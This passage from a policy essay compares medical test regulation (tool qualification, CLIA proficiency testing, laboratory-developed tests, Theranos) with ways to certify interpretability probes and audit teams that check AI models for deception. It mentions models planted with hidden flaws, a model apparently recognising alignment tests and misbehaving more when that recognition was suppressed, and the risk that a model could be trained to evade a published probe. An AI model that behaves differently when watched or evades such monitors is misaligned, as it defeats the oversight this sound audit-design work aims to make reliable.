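The clause on models makes the strongest claim. Each version of a model has different activations, so the firm would have to retrain the probe for each one. Suppose the firm's procedure for training probes has produced a good enough probe for all five versions so far. Even if those five were a random sample of the family, the procedure's true success rate could be as low as 55%, since a procedure with that rate would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Developers also change how they train their models, so the next version may differ from all five and would still need new performance data.

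### Would a qualified probe be out of date?

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A review as long as AIM-NASH's would be far too slow for that pace. Even a 90-day review of the proposal and a four-month review of the evidence, like Apple's, would take more than seven months in total, not counting the time to collect the data.

Updating AIM-NASH is difficult, even though livers change more slowly than language models. EMA's qualification covers only the locked software, so a major change might require requalification. Even minor changes have to be documented in each drug application that relies on the tool, because EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. Retraining a probe for a new model would surely count as a major change, so there is little point in qualifying one set of probe weights.

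It would make more sense to qualify the procedure for building the probe. FDA stresses in *About Biomarkers and Qualification* that it qualifies the biomarker, not the method of measuring it, so a laboratory can switch to a better instrument if it shows that the new one measures reliably. An official body could similarly approve the probe's instruction pairs, the rules for choosing its layer and threshold, and the tests that every retrained version must pass. Friends of Cancer Research wants FDA to let applicants agree in advance on planned changes and the evidence for them. With such an agreement, an audit firm might requalify its probe in days.

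But GLDH is the same enzyme whichever instrument measures it, whereas nobody has shown that deception leaves the same kind of trace in successive models. The procedure could therefore stay approved after the reason for approving it no longer holds. A new training method might change how natural deception appears in the activations without changing how planted deception does. Every retrained probe would then pass its tests on model organisms and fail in use. FDA can re-evaluate a device tool when the basis for its qualification changes. An audit body would need the same power, but it might not notice the change.

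A shared set of test cases may be a better first candidate. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes one that the agency has already qualified for heart monitors. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) collected 20 months of recordings from more than 5,000 intensive-care patients, and experts marked the life-threatening heart rhythms. Companies can pay for a report on how many of these rhythms their algorithm misses and how many false alarms it raises. The qualification covers 19 months of the data, and UCSF keeps the remaining month separate for testing. UCSF's *LAD FAQ* says the university checks the database regularly and tells FDA about corrections.

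An equivalent for audit tools could combine model organisms from several laboratories with an archive of lies confirmed from logs. Some cases should stay secret so that firms cannot tune their probes to them. The logs would remain valid evidence of what happened, but activations from an old model cannot validate a probe for a new one, so whoever ran the collection would need to keep adding cases from current models. That would require steady funding and developers' cooperation. Until such a collection exists, audit firms could submit validation data with each audit, much as drug companies do when they validate a biomarker within a single drug application.

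## CLIA: certifying the laboratory and its staff

Even a good test gives wrong results if a laboratory mixes up the samples or lets the reagents spoil. FDA's review of the product can't prevent such mistakes, so a second set of rules, CLIA, covers the laboratory. Congress passed CLIA in 1988 after negligent laboratory work harmed patients. *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) describes missed diagnoses on Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer, as a major concern at the time. The rules still forbid anyone to read more than 100 Pap slides in a day.

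According to HHS, the federal health department, nearly every American laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a CLIA certificate, even one in a doctor's office. The certificate covers the laboratory and the kinds of testing it does, but does not approve any product. The detailed rules are in part 493 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and CMS enforces them.

### Complexity and qualifications

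The rules are stricter for tests that are harder to perform. FDA scores each commercial test from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, including the training required, the work of preparing reagents and the judgement needed to interpret a result. A test scoring above 12 in total is high complexity, and one scoring 12 or less is moderate. Very simple tests, such as urine dipsticks, are exempt from most of the rules, and about three-quarters of certified laboratories do only these "waived" tests. According to ADLM, an association of laboratory professionals, a test that a laboratory has developed or modified itself counts as high complexity.

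A laboratory that does high-complexity testing needs a director, usually a pathologist or a scientist with a doctorate and board certification. It also needs supervisors and a consultant who can explain results to doctors. The people who run the tests normally need at least a two-year degree in laboratory science, whereas a high-school diploma and some training can be enough for moderate-complexity work. Supervisors assess each person twice in the first year and annually after that, using methods such as watching them work or having them test a sample whose contents are already known.

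The example probe would surely count as high complexity, because someone has to retrain it for each new model and judge the transcripts it flags. But interpretability auditing has no established professional qualification, so a certification scheme could not simply copy CLIA's list of degrees and would have to rely more on testing people's work.

### Daily controls and inspections

A laboratory normally runs two control samples with different known values each day it tests patients' samples. If a control result falls outside its limits, the laboratory must hold back the patients' results until it has fixed the problem. It also checks the calibration of most tests at least every six months, at points near the bottom, middle and top of each test's range.

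An audit team could use two stored transcripts as controls, one containing a confirmed lie and one honest. These would be very sensitive, because any change in score beyond rounding would mean that someone had changed the software, read the wrong layer or swapped the model's weights. They would not reveal that a probe had learned to detect the wrong thing.

Inspectors visit every two years. A laboratory can choose state inspectors acting for CMS or a private accreditation body that CMS has approved, such as the College of American Pathologists (CAP). CMS checks the private bodies by re-inspecting a sample of their laboratories. CMS can fine a laboratory with serious problems or take away its certificate, and it publishes an annual register of sanctioned laboratories. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the register to include the reasons for several kinds of sanction.

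Inspections can miss serious problems. In 2002 and 2003, Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore sent out HIV and hepatitis C results for more than 450 patients, although its analyser had signalled that the results might be wrong. CAP had accredited the laboratory, and the problem was discovered only after a former employee complained. CAP later switched to unannounced inspections. An audit scheme would also need unannounced inspections and a safe way for staff to report problems, because records may look in order even when reviewers have skipped half the flagged transcripts.

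### Verifying or establishing performance

Before a laboratory reports patients' results from a new test, it has to show that the test works in that laboratory. Under Section 493.1253 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), if FDA has cleared or approved the test and the laboratory has not modified it, the laboratory only has to verify that it can match the manufacturer's performance figures. For any other test, the laboratory must establish the figures itself.

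| Characteristic | Unmodified FDA-cleared or approved test | Any other test | Equivalent for the example probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Verify | Establish | Agreement with confirmed cases |
| **Precision** | Verify | Establish | Variation across retrained versions and reworded questions |
| **Reportable range** | Verify | Establish | Lengths of answer it can score |
| **Normal values** | Check that they suit local patients | Establish | Scores from clean models of the same family |
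| **Analytical sensitivity** | Not required | Establish | Smallest deceptive passage it detects |
| **Analytical specificity, including interference** | Not required | Establish | False alarms on fiction and role-play |
| **Anything else the test needs** | Not required | Establish | Effect of changes in conversation format |

The section lists the characteristics but sets no minimum for any of them. The laboratory decides what is good enough, and no regulator has to see the results before it starts reporting to doctors. An inspector may read the file a year or more later, or may never read it, because inspectors look at only some of a laboratory's tests.

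An audit firm that bought the example probe would only have to verify the seller's figures if it used the probe on the model the seller had validated it for. If the firm retrained the probe for a new model, it would have modified the test and would have to establish all the figures itself. Almost every pre-release audit would require this.

CLIA does not require a laboratory to prove clinical validity or clinical utility. A laboratory that accurately detects a variant in the MTHFR gene can meet the standard, even though the variant hardly predicts blood clots. Private accreditors can ask for more, and CAP expects evidence for clinical claims that a laboratory makes about its own tests. Under rules like CLIA's, a certified audit firm would have shown that it gets consistent scores from its probe, but not that high scores mean deception.

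### How proficiency testing works

CLIA's strongest check is its requirement that laboratories enrol in an approved external proficiency testing programme for a list of common substances and types of test. Nearly 36,000 laboratories have enrolled, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories*. The rule it describes updated the 1992 requirements, adding 29 substances to the list and removing five.

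Three times a year, the programme typically sends the laboratory five samples for each substance without saying what they contain. The staff who usually test patients' samples must test these in the same way and the same number of times. They submit the results by a deadline, and the director and whoever did the testing sign a statement that they followed the rules.

The programme compares each result with a target value, often the average from laboratories that use the same type of instrument. A glucose result, for example, must be within 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre of the target, whichever is larger. The laboratory needs four acceptable results out of five to pass, or all five for blood typing.

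After one failure, the laboratory must find and correct the cause. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, counts as unsuccessful participation. CMS may order training the first time, but it can also make the laboratory stop that kind of testing. A laboratory that has had to stop must usually wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row before it can restart.

The laboratory may not send the samples to another laboratory or compare answers with one before the deadline. The ban applies even if the laboratory would normally send a patient's sample elsewhere for confirmation. A laboratory that deliberately referred samples used to lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owner could not run any laboratory for two years. Congress gave CMS more discretion in 2012, after hospitals had faced these penalties for what seemed to be honest mistakes. Since 2014, CMS has reserved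 the harshest penalties for repeat offenders and for laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their own. In milder cases, it can suspend the certificate for a shorter time or impose a fine and training.

### Does passing predict routine performance?

With only five samples per round, a laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong on average will still pass a round about 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. It has only about a 17% chance of failing two of the year's three rounds.

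A more serious complaint is that laboratories take special care with samples they know are tests. In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, a 1985 study by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), Hansen, Caudill and Boone tried to avoid this by having methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. The worst laboratories missed every sample containing cocaine, and even the best one missed 11% of those containing barbiturates. The researchers concluded that laboratories were more careful with known test samples than with routine ones.

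That study predates CLIA, but a later one had similar results. In *Evaluation of Mycology Laboratory Proficiency Testing* (1999), Reilly, Salkin and colleagues compared how well New York laboratories identified fungi in announced tests and in patients' samples. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, the most familiar yeast, but significantly higher in patients' samples for several other common species. Extra care during the tests may explain part of the difference, but the researchers suspected that the test samples were also easier to identify, because the programme had sent ideal specimens grown in ideal conditions.

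A laboratory can also cheat on proficiency tests. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder later went to prison for fraud, had got different results from its own device and conventional machines on proficiency samples, and that it had reported only the conventional machines' results.

Proficiency testing therefore mostly measures how well a laboratory can perform when it tries. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because a laboratory that does badly at its most careful is unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. In a letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology cites more than a decade of excellent proficiency results for tests that laboratories developed themselves (AMP (2026)). Those results are good evidence of skill but probably overstate routine accuracy.

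### The 2026 request for information

Most of CLIA's technical standards date from 1992. On 16 July 2026, CMS and CDC began the first broad review since then by asking the public whether to update them. Earlier requests covered only parts of the rules. CMS's *Request for Information* (2018) concerned staffing, fees, tissue typing and the referral of proficiency samples, and CMS (2023) asked about pathology and the study of chromosomes.

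The new request covers topics from breath tests to cybersecurity, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Its questions include how laboratories establish performance for tests that FDA has not cleared or approved, and which characteristics, such as clinical validity, the current rules overlook.

In its reply, AMP goes further and asks CMS to make laboratories establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. The association says its members already do this and that CMS could require it without a new law. It also wants CLIA to be the only federal regime for these tests, a position it has defended in court against FDA.

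The proposal would close CLIA's largest gap in practice only if CMS also set a standard for the evidence. AMP lists 13 acceptable kinds, from clinical trials to case histories and "other evidence deemed appropriate by the Secretary". The list uses "or", so any one kind is enough, and a laboratory might satisfy the rule with a few case histories. Under a similar rule for AI audits, a firm could meet the requirement to show that its probe detects deception by describing three transcripts in which it did.

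The agencies also ask how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they check that it works. ADLM (2026) replied that AI tools should meet the same validation and monitoring standards as other laboratory tests. CAP's *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) argues that CLIA is already an adequate baseline and that pathologists, not AI, must make the diagnosis. It adds that laboratories cannot properly validate an AI system if the maker withholds essential information as proprietary. Audit teams would have the same problem with a probe whose seller kept its training examples secret, because they could not check how many of the examples came from role-play.

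"Data-only" facilities analyse genetic data or digital images but never handle a sample. Under current guidance they generally do not need a CLIA certificate, according to Epstein Becker Green. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that they have received enquiries about whether such facilities need one. An AI audit firm does much the same work, since it reads activations on the developer's computers and takes away scores. A scheme that copied CLIA's present boundary could therefore exempt the firms it was meant to cover.

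Lippiello and Maitland (2026), in *The Future of Lab Compliance*, advised laboratories to plan for tougher oversight, but Sundling passed on a notice from the American Society for Clinical Pathology that CMS was likely to propose looser rules. By October CMS had proposed to let scientists with doctorates direct high-complexity laboratories without board certification, a change that ADLM (2026) strongly opposes. CMS had already relaxed some requirements for directors of moderate-complexity laboratories, as CAP's *CMS eases lab personnel rules with new guidance* explains. Weaker requirements for directors would make CLIA depend more on proficiency testing and inspections. Epstein Becker Green thinks that formal proposals on the request's other topics could follow within one to three years.

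### A proficiency round for audit teams

Proficiency testing would be the most useful part of CLIA to copy, because it tests what people can do without anyone first having to decide which degrees they need. Twice a year, an official body could give each audit team about a dozen models. Some would be model organisms with undisclosed flaws and the rest would be clean, and the number of each would vary between rounds.

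CLIA allows only nonprofit organisations and government agencies to run proficiency programmes. The organiser of an audit round should likewise have no audits or audit tools to sell. It should commission the models from at least three unrelated groups, since the results in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaws. The clean models would need a similar amount of extra training on harmless material. Otherwise, a team could pick out the flawed models by detecting the extra training alone.

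To keep the flaws secret, the organiser should reveal them only to the people who build or grade each model, and bar those people from working for a team. Teams would work on the organiser's computers and could not copy the models or discuss them with other firms. Before the round, the organiser would publish a cryptographic hash of the answer key, a short code that would no longer match the key if anyone edited it. Afterwards, it would publish the flaws and retire the models, because teams would soon learn to recognise any that it reused.

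For each model, the team would name one flaw, report that it found none, or say that it could not test the model. Graders would compare each report with the key without knowing which team had written it. If a team reported a flaw in a clean model, the graders should investigate before counting it as a false alarm, since the model might have a flaw that nobody planted. The test could include an extra model that answers only in Welsh. A team that relied on the example probe should decline to score this model, because the probe's context of use covers only English.

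Suppose a round has eight flawed models and four clean ones. A team passes if it names at least six of the flaws and reports a flaw in at most one clean model. The table shows how two teams would do if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm on any clean model.

| | Finds 80% of flaws | Finds 50% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes a single round** | 79% | 14% |
| **Fails at least two of three rounds** | 12% | 94% |

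The better team would fail a single round about one time in five, so CLIA's practice of waiting for a second failure makes sense here too. This pass mark may be too high at first, since investigations in *AuditBench* often failed even with the best tool. The organiser could publish results without penalties for the first few rounds, then set the mark once it knows what good teams can achieve.

Teams would be tempted to put their best people on the round, so the organiser should record the staff, tools, hours and computing power each team uses and compare them with the firm's ordinary audits. Unannounced tests would be better still. A developer could give the team a model organism as if it were the next model due for release. This would be easier than sending disguised urine samples through a clinic, because the team already works on the developer's computers. The organiser should choose the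 flaw and keep the result from the developer, who might otherwise choose an auditor that misses certain problems.

The models in such a round could still be too easy, like the ideal fungi in New York. Adding confirmed cases of false reporting from real models would help, but a pass would still show only that a team can find the kinds of flaws people know how to plant or confirm.

### What certifying the team adds

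Certifying the team would catch mistakes that a review of the example probe could not. A firm might read the wrong layer, format the conversations incorrectly or let tired reviewers skim the flagged transcripts. It might also fail to follow up a good clue, as the AI investigator in *AuditBench* often did. Circuit analysis needs this check even more, because its results depend so much on the analyst's choices.

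A team's certificate would also stay useful longer than a tool's approval. When a developer replaces its model, the probe's validation data no longer apply, but a team that has repeatedly shown it can validate probes on unfamiliar models is still likely to do so well on the new one. Inspectors could review the team between releases instead of delaying each release.

But a team's skill does not make its tool valid. A careful team would get consistent, well-documented scores from a probe that detects role-play instead of lying, and might pass a proficiency testing round if the planted lies resembled role-play. A certificate also would not make the example probe suitable for statement B. The evidence file should include the team's certificate, its last three proficiency results and the control scores from each day of the audit, along with the probe's validation data.

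## Laboratory-developed tests: tools built and used by one organisation

Many laboratories design some of their own tests instead of buying them. Regulators use the term laboratory-developed test (LDT) for a test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Most LDTs reach patients without any FDA review. An AI developer that builds an interpretability tool and runs it on its own models is in much the same position as these laboratories, because one organisation makes the tool, uses it and reports the result.

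### Fifty years of enforcement discretion

When Congress gave FDA power over medical devices in 1976, the agency believed that the law covered LDTs but chose not to enforce it for most of them, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, writes that specialists in a single hospital laboratory typically performed the LDTs of that time by hand and in small numbers.

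LDTs later became a much larger business. Central laboratories now market them across the country and run them with automated machines and complex software. Some companies also sold tests as LDTs even though no single laboratory had designed, made and used them, as the definition requires.

FDA tried several times to change its policy. In 1992 it drafted a document claiming authority over "home-brew" tests, but laboratories objected and the agency never finished it. In 2014 it proposed to phase in regulation over nine years. A House committee told it to stop in 2016, and FDA put the plan aside in January 2017. In 2020, lawyers at its parent department questioned whether LDTs were devices at all.

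### A device or a service?

On 6 May 2024, FDA added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. The rule would have applied device requirements to LDTs over four years, starting with problem reports and ending with review before sale. FDA planned to keep waiving some requirements for most existing tests, tests that New York State had approved, and some tests that hospitals made for an unmet need. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories.

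The laboratories' trade association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the rule nationwide. The law defines a device by listing things such as instruments, machines, implants and "in vitro reagents". Jordan reasoned that these are all physical objects, whereas an LDT is a service that professionals perform using such objects. Similarly, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray depends on a device but is not itself a device.

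FDA had argued that reagents and instruments together form a test system, whoever assembles them. It also said that CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers the test's design. Jordan replied that, on FDA's reading, nearly every medical procedure would count as manufacturing a device, and that Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA in 1988 if FDA already had authority over these tests.

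The ruling settled who has legal power over LDTs, but not whether the tests are good enough. Papagiannopoulos notes that for most LDTs, no federal rule now covers clinical validity. She also thinks the case might have gone the other way before 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

The government did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 FDA deleted the ten words. It described the deletion as a formality, but in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) it estimated that losing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion a year. FDA cautioned that the ranges around these figures overlap and that the estimates leave out any effect on innovation.

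FDA still regulates the instruments, reagents, kits and some of the software that companies sell to laboratories, as Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) explains.

The distinction between a device and a service would matter a great deal for the example probe. If the audit firm sold the software to AI developers, the probe would resemble a kit. Because the firm's own staff run it, it is closer to an LDT, though its weights and threshold would be the same either way. A law that covered only audit tools sold as products would therefore miss most audits. It would be better to base the requirements on how the result is used, for example in deciding whether to release a model.

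### What Congress has tried

Congress has considered two opposite solutions since 2020. The VALID Act would have put kits and LDTs into one new category under FDA, while the VITAL Act would have declared LDTs a professional service under CLIA. Neither has passed, despite several attempts. The FDA approach came closest in 2022, when a Senate committee voted 13 to 9 for a bill that combined new LDT rules with the renewal of FDA's fees, according to AHA's *Senate FDA bill clears committee, would modify regulatory framework*. The House version had no LDT rules, and Congress left them out of the final law.

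The latest attempt is H.R. 8890, which Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced on 19 May 2026. It would write the Texas ruling into law by excluding LDTs from the definition of a device. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Congress Releases Full Text of 45-page CLIA Reform Bill* (2026) includes a detailed AI-generated summary of the bill.

Under the bill, a laboratory would need reasonable assurance that an LDT for patients has analytical and clinical validity. The laboratory would judge this for itself, using almost any kind of documented evidence, including case histories. It could ask an approved outside reviewer to confirm its judgement but would not have to. Approval by New York State or a favourable assessment by MolDX, a programme that evaluates molecular tests for Medicare, would count as confirmation. FDA could also act as a reviewer but could not apply its device standards.

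Each laboratory would also enter its tests in a public database, with a summary of their performance. For a new test without outside confirmation, it would also have to summarise the evidence of clinical validity. If CMS received credible information that an unconfirmed test was inadequate, and reached the same conclusion after an inquiry, the laboratory would have to stop using the test until an outside reviewer had confirmed its validity.

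This is an efficient way to direct outside review to the tests that need it most, but only if somebody notices a problem. Doctors may notice when a test keeps contradicting their patients' symptoms, but an AI developer whose probe misses deception may see no contradiction, because the deceptive answers look honest.

H.R. 8890 has little chance of passing soon. It had no cosponsors or Senate counterpart when its text came out in June, and Dunn retires at the end of the year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

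### Are unreviewed tests worse?

FDA set out its case in November 2015, in a report on 20 LDTs that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. The report came out just before a congressional hearing. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, suggests the timing may have been partly a response to questions about evidence of harm raised at an earlier hearing.

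The laboratories answered within a month. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) reviews the cases and concludes that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few. Some of its objections are strong. One ovarian cancer test on FDA's list, Ovacheck, had never been on sale in the United States. FDA also criticised DNA tests that screen pregnant women's blood for chromosome disorders in the fetus. The older screening FDA suggested instead had a false-positive rate of 5% to 6% for Down's syndrome, compared with 0.08% in a study of the DNA test.

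Other objections are weaker. FDA reported eight false positives from a Lyme disease test that a laboratory had run 50,000 to 70,000 times, and the association calculated an error rate of 0.016% from this. But that rate counts only the errors that were discovered. The association also admitted that OvaSure, another ovarian cancer test, lacked validity. For this and several other tests, including one for fibromyalgia, it argued that a "modernized" CLIA would have dealt with the problem, although the existing CLIA had not.

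Twenty cases out of many thousands of tests cannot show how often LDTs fail, or whether they fail more often than reviewed tests. Researchers have to compare the two kinds on the same samples to find out. Kim, Bartley and colleagues did so in *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS* (2018), using 6,897 results from College of American Pathologists proficiency testing. The samples contained known variants of three genes that doctors check when choosing cancer drugs. LDTs and FDA-approved tests were both more than 97% accurate overall.

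Neither LDTs nor approved tests were consistently more accurate across variants. For one rare variant of BRAF, LDTs were right 88.0% of the time and approved tests 66.1%, according to G2 Intelligence's *LDTs, FDA-Approved Companion Diagnostics Perform Similarly* (2018). For EGFR as a whole, approved tests were slightly more accurate, at 99.1% compared with 97.6% for LDTs.

The study is good evidence that laboratories can build accurate tests for well-understood genes, but it has two weaknesses as a comparison. The laboratories knew that these were test samples and may have taken extra care. Also, more than 60% of those using an approved test had changed the approved procedure, for example to accept other types of sample, which legally made the test an LDT. Much of the study therefore compared tests that laboratories had designed with tests they had modified.

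Another comparison, of EGFR tests for lung cancer, found a small advantage for the reviewed test. *The Clinical and Economic Impact of Inaccurate EGFR Mutation Tests* gives these figures for an FDA-approved test called cobas and for the LDTs in a European drug trial:

| | cobas | LDTs |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| **Specificity** | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| **No valid result** | 8.9% | 15.6% |

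If 150 of 1,000 patients had a mutation and every test gave a valid result, the LDTs would produce about 19 false positives and cobas about six. The LDTs would miss about five mutations and cobas about three. Laboratories in a drug trial may well be better than average, and the study describes evidence on LDTs in general as sparse.

A pilot study called SPOT/Dx was less favourable to LDTs. It reported limitations in laboratories' own gene-sequencing tests for cancer, including disagreements with an FDA-approved test. A committee of the College of American Pathologists thought the pilot's methods had affected the outcome. In *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists* (2024), it reanalysed the data using the methods of proficiency testing. The college accredits laboratories and sells proficiency testing, so it is not neutral, but it is right that the choice of samples and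 scoring rules can change the result.

All these comparisons concern analytical validity, but the worst tests on FDA's list lacked clinical validity. On the present evidence, the average LDT for a well-studied gene is about as good as a reviewed test, and the main danger comes from a few tests whose claims have no basis. Interpretability tools are more like those few tests than the average LDT, because researchers still disagree about what many of the tools' measurements mean.

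### Theranos

The most notorious LDTs came from Theranos, which began selling blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. It claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Because it ran the tests in its own laboratories, it could sell them as LDTs without showing FDA that they were accurate. FDA cleared one Theranos test, for herpes, in July 2015, and the company used the clearance to promote its technology as a whole.

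FDA inspectors visited Theranos later that summer. They found that its small tube for finger-prick blood was a medical device that the company was shipping between states without clearance. Theranos soon stopped using the tube for almost all its tests. The tube clearly fell within FDA's powers, but the accuracy of most of the tests remained outside its review.

CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015, after a former employee complained. Inspectors found that the laboratory had reported patients' results even when quality control checks failed. In one month of 2014, more than a quarter of the checks on the company's own devices were outside the acceptable range. CMS also found unqualified staff and inadequate supervision. In January 2016 it told Theranos that faults in its blood-clotting and related work put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos later voided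 two years of results from its own devices, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016.

CLIA inspectors had missed the problem earlier. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, describes a late 2013 inspection in *Bad Blood* (2018). The inspector saw the room with the conventional machines, but managers hid the room with the company's own devices.

Supporters of FDA review often cite Theranos. Review before sale would probably have helped, because the company would have had to compare its devices with established methods. But Theranos hid a room from an inspector, so it might also have falsified a study. Its quality control failures already broke CLIA's rules, so better inspections could have stopped the testing sooner without a new law. An AI audit scheme needs both review before sale and good inspections, and inspectors should ask for a full list of the tools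 in use before they visit.

### Interpretability findings in system cards

AI developers publish the results of safety tests in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. For example, Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 presents interpretability findings as evidence about the model's alignment. The researchers who built the interpretability tools worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

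The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model at different stages of training. On transcripts from alignment tests, many of the features that had grown most seemed to concern fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. They then ran the suppression experiment, which made the model misbehave more in some cases.

The card discloses some real validation. The team suppressed features to test whether they caused the behaviour, and suppressed random features for comparison, to check that the change was not simply due to interference with the model's activations.

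However, the card gives no sensitivity or specificity for the tools, so readers cannot tell how often the "suspicious content" features respond to something else, or how much recognition of tests remained after the suppression. If a lot remained, the experiment would understate the problem. The card also does not report that a second team repeated the analysis, or give a result, set in advance, that would have delayed the release.

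Anthropic's researchers had tested similar tools in the blind exercise with the planted objective, which is helpful background but involved a different model. Under CLIA, a laboratory that modifies a test must establish the test's performance again. AI developers have no such duty, so in this respect their tools have less oversight than an LDT.

### For and against in-house tools

The best argument for in-house tools is that developers can examine a model's weights, its training data and earlier versions saved during training. Outsiders rarely get all of these, and in the blind exercise the only team that failed was the only one without such access. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysis needed the earlier versions.

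In-house teams can also improve their tools faster. They can change a probe and try it on the newest model the same day, while an outside reviewer might still be arranging access. Many medical advances began with in-house work. Laboratories developed their own tests for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some LDTs later became part of FDA-approved kits. Requiring approval for every internal experiment would discourage the research that auditors most need.

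The conflict of interest is worse for AI developers than for medical laboratories, though. A laboratory usually gets paid whether a patient's result is positive or negative, and an outside doctor orders the test and can question an odd result. Jordan relied on this relationship when he described LDTs as a service. An AI developer orders its own test, and a clean result lets it release a product worth billions of dollars. Even honest researchers may examine a worrying result more sceptically than a reassuring one.

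Selective reporting is a particular risk. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and an in-house team runs ten independent analyses that each have a 30% chance of finding it. At least one will find it 97% of the time, but on average seven will miss it. If the system card describes only those seven, readers will think a flawed model had just an 8% chance (0.7^7) of passing them all, even though ten analyses of a flawed model will typically produce about seven clean results to report.

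### Intermediate rules

Medicine already has rules that fall between full FDA review and leaving the laboratory to decide. New York State's programme reviews certain LDTs before laboratories use them, and considers both analytical and clinical validity. MolDX looks at clinical validity and utility when deciding whether Medicare should pay. H.R. 8890 would add public disclosure and a review after credible complaints. A scheme for in-house audit tools could combine these, with stricter rules when more depends on the result:

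| How the developer uses the result | What a rule could require | Closest medical precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **To find faults during training** | Internal records only | Stains sold only for research |
| **As supporting evidence in a system card** | Public performance data and a list of every analysis | The database in H.R. 8890 |
| **As a reason to release the model** | Outside review of the tool before use | New York State's review |
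| **For any safety claim, after a credible complaint** | No further reliance on the tool until an outsider has reviewed it | CMS inquiries in H.R. 8890 |

A developer could avoid the requirements in the third row by calling its result "supporting evidence" while the board treated it as decisive. The disclosures in the second row therefore have to be good enough for outsiders to judge the tool. The developer should publish its list of planned analyses before running them, then report them all, including those that failed or gave unclear results. It could do this without publishing the probe's weights, which someone might use to train a model to evade the probe.

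The rules should also cover modified tools. Most laboratories in the cancer gene study had changed their approved tests, and almost every audit team will retrain its probe for a new model. If modifying a tool removed it from the scheme, as can happen in medicine, the scheme would cover hardly any tools.

If an AI developer built its own version of the example probe, the evidence file would need two additions. The first is a record of who built the probe, who ran it and whether their pay depends on the release. The second is a check that an outsider runs on the developer's computers. The outsider could quickly rescore 100 randomly chosen stored answers and compare the results with the developer's. If the developer had altered 5% of the scores, the outsider would find at least one altered score more than 99% of the time. To check that the probe detects deception at all, the outsider would also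 have to bring model organisms that the developer had never seen.

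## COVID-19 tests: what happened when evidence was relaxed

Outside checks take time, and a regulator sometimes has to decide before anyone has done them, as FDA had to in early 2020. On 4 February, the US health secretary declared that a new coronavirus justified the emergency use of diagnostic tests. Over the rest of the year, FDA let hundreds of tests onto the market with much less evidence than usual.

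### The emergency standard

After such a declaration, section 564 of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act lets FDA authorise tests that it has not cleared or approved. To grant an emergency use authorisation (EUA), FDA only has to reasonably believe that the test "may be effective", whereas full approval requires reasonable assurance, as *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* explains. FDA must also judge that the likely benefits outweigh the risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The maker doesn't need a predicate.

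An EUA has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or FDA revokes the authorisation. Laboratories then get a date after which they can't use the test, and the College of American Pathologists tells them to throw away remaining stock. A maker that wants to keep its test on the market must go through ordinary review, as BioFire did in 2021 when it obtained a De Novo for a test that included COVID-19. FDA later said it would consider EUA requests mainly for tests with a significant public health benefit or an unmet need, according to RAPS's *FDA wants COVID test developers to shift from EUAs*.

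### The antibody tests

An antibody test detects the immune system's response to a virus, not the virus. Antibodies usually take a week or more to appear, so the test can suggest that someone has had an infection but is a poor way to diagnose a current one. This made antibody tests seem less risky than tests for the virus. FDA was also under pressure to move faster. In February, faults in the CDC's virus test had delayed testing at public health laboratories, while other laboratories needed an EUA before they could use tests they had developed.

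On 16 March, FDA said companies could sell antibody tests without an EUA if they validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. The labelling had to state that FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result should not be the only basis for a diagnosis. Within two weeks, 37 commercial makers had told FDA they planned to sell tests. By the end of April, 164 had done so, according to Fierce Biotech.

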